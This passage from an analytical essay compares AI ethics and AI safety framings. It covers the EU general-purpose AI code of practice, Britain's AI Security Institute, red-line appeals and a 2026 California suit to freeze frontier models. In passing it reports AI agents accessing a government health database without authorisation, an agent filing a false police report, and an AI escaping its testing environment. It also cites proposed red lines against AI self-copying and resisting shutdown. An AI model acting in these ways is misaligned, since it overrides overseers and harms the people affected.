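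Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm, and their definition leaves these out. If funders and conferences adopted the definition, ethics researchers would lose something too, because they would have no obvious place to argue that a company has no right to choose a model's values for everyone.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, give some idea of how a merger might go. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the fields together. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than the others did. One interviewee said that bridging at the conference "didn't quite work this year", and another said that "the safety groups have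 money and presence". Bo and colleagues warn that unification from above could lead to "epistemic collapse", meaning that the field would lose its variety of ways of finding things out.

One interviewee said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and could not run a planned $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI. If these two kinds of research had to compete for the same budget, the cheaper computational work would have a large advantage, even on questions that only a study of people can answer.

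These interviews were with a few people, most of whom had chosen to attend a conference about cooperation. Researchers who want nothing to do with the other field probably stayed away, so a merger might meet more resistance than Bo and colleagues found. But 77 of the 93 people they surveyed said they worked in more than one research area, so many researchers can evidently work across the boundary without a merger.

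Separate fields can also catch each other's mistakes. If everyone had the same funders and reviewers, their shared assumptions would be less likely to face a serious challenge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging the two fields, accept that confrontation can expose whose evidence a field takes seriously and whose it ignores. After an incident like July's, separately funded safety and ethics teams could examine the same records and publish their own reports. This would partly address Gebru's complaint about METR's closeness to the companies.

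## What each framing asks of governments and companies

A government writing a law about AI has to decide which harms the law covers, even though researchers in AI ethics and AI safety can ignore each other's work. The framings suggest different laws because they differ on what causes the harm and how long it is safe to wait before acting.

| Remedy | Framing that mainly supports it | When it works | What it can miss |
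|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, containment and pauses | Existential risk | Before release | A tyrant's model that obeys perfectly |
| Rights impact assessment and access to remedy | Human rights | Before use and after an injury | Disasters that leave no court to act |
| Bans on particular uses | Dignity and human rights | Before use | Dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet |
| Liability, antitrust and labour protection | Injustice and concentrated power | Mostly after harm | Damage too large for a company to pay for |

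An organisation does a rights impact assessment before using a system, to work out whom it might harm, who will supervise it and how people can complain. Such an assessment would have required the Dutch tax authority to explain why its program considered citizenship. Labour protections can come from contracts as well as laws. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood writers won a contract term that says studios cannot make them use AI.

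Liability and antitrust rely on courts, so they tend to be slow. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports seven new product liability suits against OpenAI over psychological harm that plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. That month, Meta defeated a US antitrust case that had begun in 2020. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the state's later suit for deceptive marketing, public nuisance and breach of a duty of care.

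Someone who accepts Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk would want all four kinds of remedy. But regulators and companies have limited staff, and they will usually work first on the risks named in an official list. Two disputes over such lists in early 2025 show how much the wording matters.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how. Companies may comply in other ways, but those that follow the code are presumed to comply, according to Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part in drafting the code. The table shows how where the code placed loss of control and two groups of rights changed.

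| Text | Loss of control | Discrimination | Privacy and sexual abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list | Last on the main list | Not on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list | On the main list if large-scale and illegal | Additional risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Compulsory | Companies must consider it but may rule it out | Companies must consider them but may rule them out |

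Rights groups objected from the beginning. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation in Brussels, called the first draft's priorities "backwards" because they put speculative dangers above documented ones. It pointed out that developers would concentrate on whatever was on the list, and described loss of control as "quite fuzzily conceptualised". The complaint was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face.

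CDT Europe also objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal". Discrimination against a small minority might never be large-scale, even though the right to non-discrimination exists mainly to protect minorities. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept both words.

The third draft caused a much bigger dispute. The drafters gave three reasons for making the assessment of risks to rights optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reports the first, which was that other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for particular uses of AI, dealt with these risks better. The drafters also wanted compliance to be easy for companies that already had safety frameworks. Finally, they argued that a systemic risk must arise from the special abilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler software can also discriminate.

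In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories answered each point. They said that all but one of the companies' frameworks failed to address human rights meaningfully, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. They added that some risks begin in the model itself, before anyone builds a product with it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a collection of images used to train AI. Researchers could find child abuse material in it only because it was public, and nobody outside a company can check training data that the company keeps secret.

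The legal argument is more evenly balanced than either side admitted. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which supports the drafters. But the same sentence lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk can damage, so it was hard to justify treating all risks to those rights as optional.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these four a "mandatory floor". Companies must also list other possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic.

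If a company finds that its model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower, it has to consider the problem and ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. If older models have the same bias, the company can dismiss the risk by arguing that it fails the first condition, but it cannot dismiss loss of control this way.

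The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not be permanent, so July's events would probably qualify. The code also connects the framings in a way few safety papers do, by giving disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise, but notes that fundamental rights barely feature in the four specified risks. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, the Dutch organisation ALLAI was more positive about rights but criticised the process as dominated by industry. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, welcomed the provisions on rights and said the companies had won "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose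 AI code of practice*.

The code's signatories also recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle where data do not yet allow a complete assessment. This gives some support to the human rights argument of Druzin and colleagues, who want to extend precaution beyond the environment, although a voluntary code is much weaker evidence than a court ruling. But the companies write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so Türk's objection that no company should decide this alone still applies.

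OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### How the EU has applied the code

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand access to models, but the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

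The four specified risks have shaped much of the practical work. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that tests models on all four. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at a safety meeting with the Commission, companies that had signed the code talked about forecasting dangerous abilities and about harmful manipulation.

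The drafters' argument that other laws would protect rights is weaker now that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for many high-risk uses, in areas such as hiring and welfare. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that these rules are delayed until December 2027, or until August 2028 for uses built into regulated products. Companies must already guard against loss of control, but an authority that uses AI to assess benefit claims has at least another year before most of the rules written for it apply. Data protection law still covers some of the gap.

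Campaigners have done better on sexual abuse imagery. The EU amendments that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent, a much stronger measure than requiring companies to assess the risk. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

### Britain's AI Security Institute

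When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and its remit no longer covered bias or free speech, GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports.

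In a statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on", which is difficult to reconcile with Sunak's description. He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition. But paying for fairer software cannot replace a team of scientists who test the leading companies' models.

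The institute kept working on loss of control after its change of name, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also kept working on criminal use of AI but stopped working on discrimination.

Kyle (2025), a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, listed child sexual abuse among the security risks that the institute would study, along with weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. A few weeks later, the EU's third draft classed child abuse imagery as a matter of fundamental rights and made considering it optional. The same harm received more attention where officials called it a security problem. Campaigners against discrimination have not found a similar way to have it classed as a security problem.

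Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the industry's power, objected to a new partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory. It argued that advanced models have security flaws that could endanger the armed forces. An institute that helps the military use AI may also find it awkward to report that a model is unsuitable.

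### Red lines and the statement on superintelligence

Two public appeals in autumn 2025 drew signatures from people who use different framings. In September, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the journalist Maria Ressa, and Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The Future Society, one of the organisers, had also signed the civil society letter about the EU's code.

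The call leaves governments to choose the red lines, but its organisers suggested examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance and letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what the AI does, such as copying itself without permission or resisting being switched off. This range helps to explain the call's broad support, because a human rights lawyer and a safety researcher could each find their greatest fear among the examples.

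In October the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a shorter and more demanding statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The introduction mentions extinction and "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control". Hinton, Bengio and Robinson signed again. So did the Vatican's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

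The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support. The first condition addresses Carlsmith's worry that a system might seek power, and the second addresses Häggström's complaint that nobody has consented to the risk. A company could meet one condition without the other, and the statement does not specify who would judge whether either has been met. The prohibition would not have helped the Dutch parents, because it covers only one future technology. The people who agree on it disagree about much else.

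A year later, four months before the deadline for red lines, governments had reached no such agreement, according to The Next Web's report on Türk's own call for them. The EU already bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. None of these bans limits a model's capabilities. Türk wanted that kind of limit when he called an AI that escapes its testing environment "too powerful".

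### Independent verification

Any red line needs someone to check whether people respect it, and independent checks have wide support. Türk, the Institute for Human Rights and Business and Gebru all want them, and safety researchers already do much of the outside testing.

Those who agree on the principle still have to decide what inspectors should check and what access they need. An inspector checking whether a model can copy itself needs the model, secure computers and permission to try hard to make it misbehave. Checking whether a welfare office discriminates requires claimants' files and the office's decisions. An inspection body would need staff for both jobs, because staff who only test models would have missed the Dutch affair, and staff who only review welfare decisions would have missed July's attack.

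Inspectors also have to be free to report what they find. The EU's code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. METR had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The Next Web calls independent verification the demand the industry has "most consistently resisted". If inspectors cannot stop a release, even a thorough inspection may achieve little unless somebody else can.

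### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to use such a power under consumer law. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, is directed at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Public Citizen is an old consumer group and Heat Initiative campaigns on child safety, so people who work on present harms are arguing from the risk of extinction.

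California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The plaintiffs say that five of the companies' practices are unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under this law, but they can ask a judge to order a company to stop a practice if it has caused them to lose money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend staff time countering the practice. A nonprofit may therefore be able to sue over a danger to everyone, much as the association of older Swiss women did over climate change.

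Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing that week for its planned share sale, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

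When the plaintiffs use the executives' warnings as evidence, the companies' lawyers must either contradict the executives by calling the danger far-fetched or accept it and explain why the work should continue. But a warning is not an admission of breaking the law. The plaintiffs have firmer evidence in this year's incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that another agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

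The incidents might justify an order to contain AI agents better, but a freeze on all new models would need much stronger justification. California judges sometimes decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and whether to halt an industry is a very complicated one. As of the day after the plaintiffs filed, no court had ruled and no company had responded.

### Regulatory capture

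Gebru's main objection to safety rules is that the companies will end up writing them. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Applied to AI, the objection is that rules designed to prevent extinction may favour large companies over small ones and may replace laws that already make companies pay for harm.

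The first part is mostly about fixed costs. A safety assessment that costs £5 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns £5 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns £10 million. CDT Europe raised this concern about small and open-source developers. Large companies can also influence what a rule covers. The third draft of the EU's code, for example, was meant to suit frameworks that those companies had written for themselves.

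Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to assess systemic risks normally applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which a small company making a tool to revive a language would never reach. But Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared to fall below this threshold while rivalling some of the best models available. The AI Office can extend the duty to such a model, but only if its staff notice the danger.

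American nuclear power provides a precedent for the second part. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, because private insurers would not cover the full risk. Operators had to obtain licences and follow safety rules, but they would not have had to compensate victims of a very large accident in full. Anthropic's warning about insurance might one day support a request for similar treatment. Gebru already suspects that the voluntary standards signed at the White House in September are meant to keep existing laws from applying.

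Safety rules do not have to limit liability, however. Congress limited liability in 1957 through a separate provision, and it could have required licences without that provision. Liability is also not enough by itself. A company worth $500 billion that risks causing $5 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. People who fear a catastrophe therefore have good reason to want both rules before release and liability afterwards.

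The companies' behaviour supports only part of the capture argument. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Public Citizen complains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks while trying to weaken or block safeguards. Many large companies seem to prefer voluntary standards, which cost less than binding safety rules and can still make new laws look unnecessary. We would expect them to welcome binding rules if those rules only worked in their favour. Capture is therefore a stronger argument against letting companies regulate themselves than against regulation.

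Three proposals before the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to a December 2026 article in Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes close to the reversed burden of proof that Druzin and colleagues want. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how willing the regulator was to block a model.

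The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, the excuse Gebru fears. The draft would regulate catastrophic risk and increase developers' liability, contrary to what the capture argument predicts. Evaluators who work inside a company every day could still grow too close to its staff, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, half of the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover.
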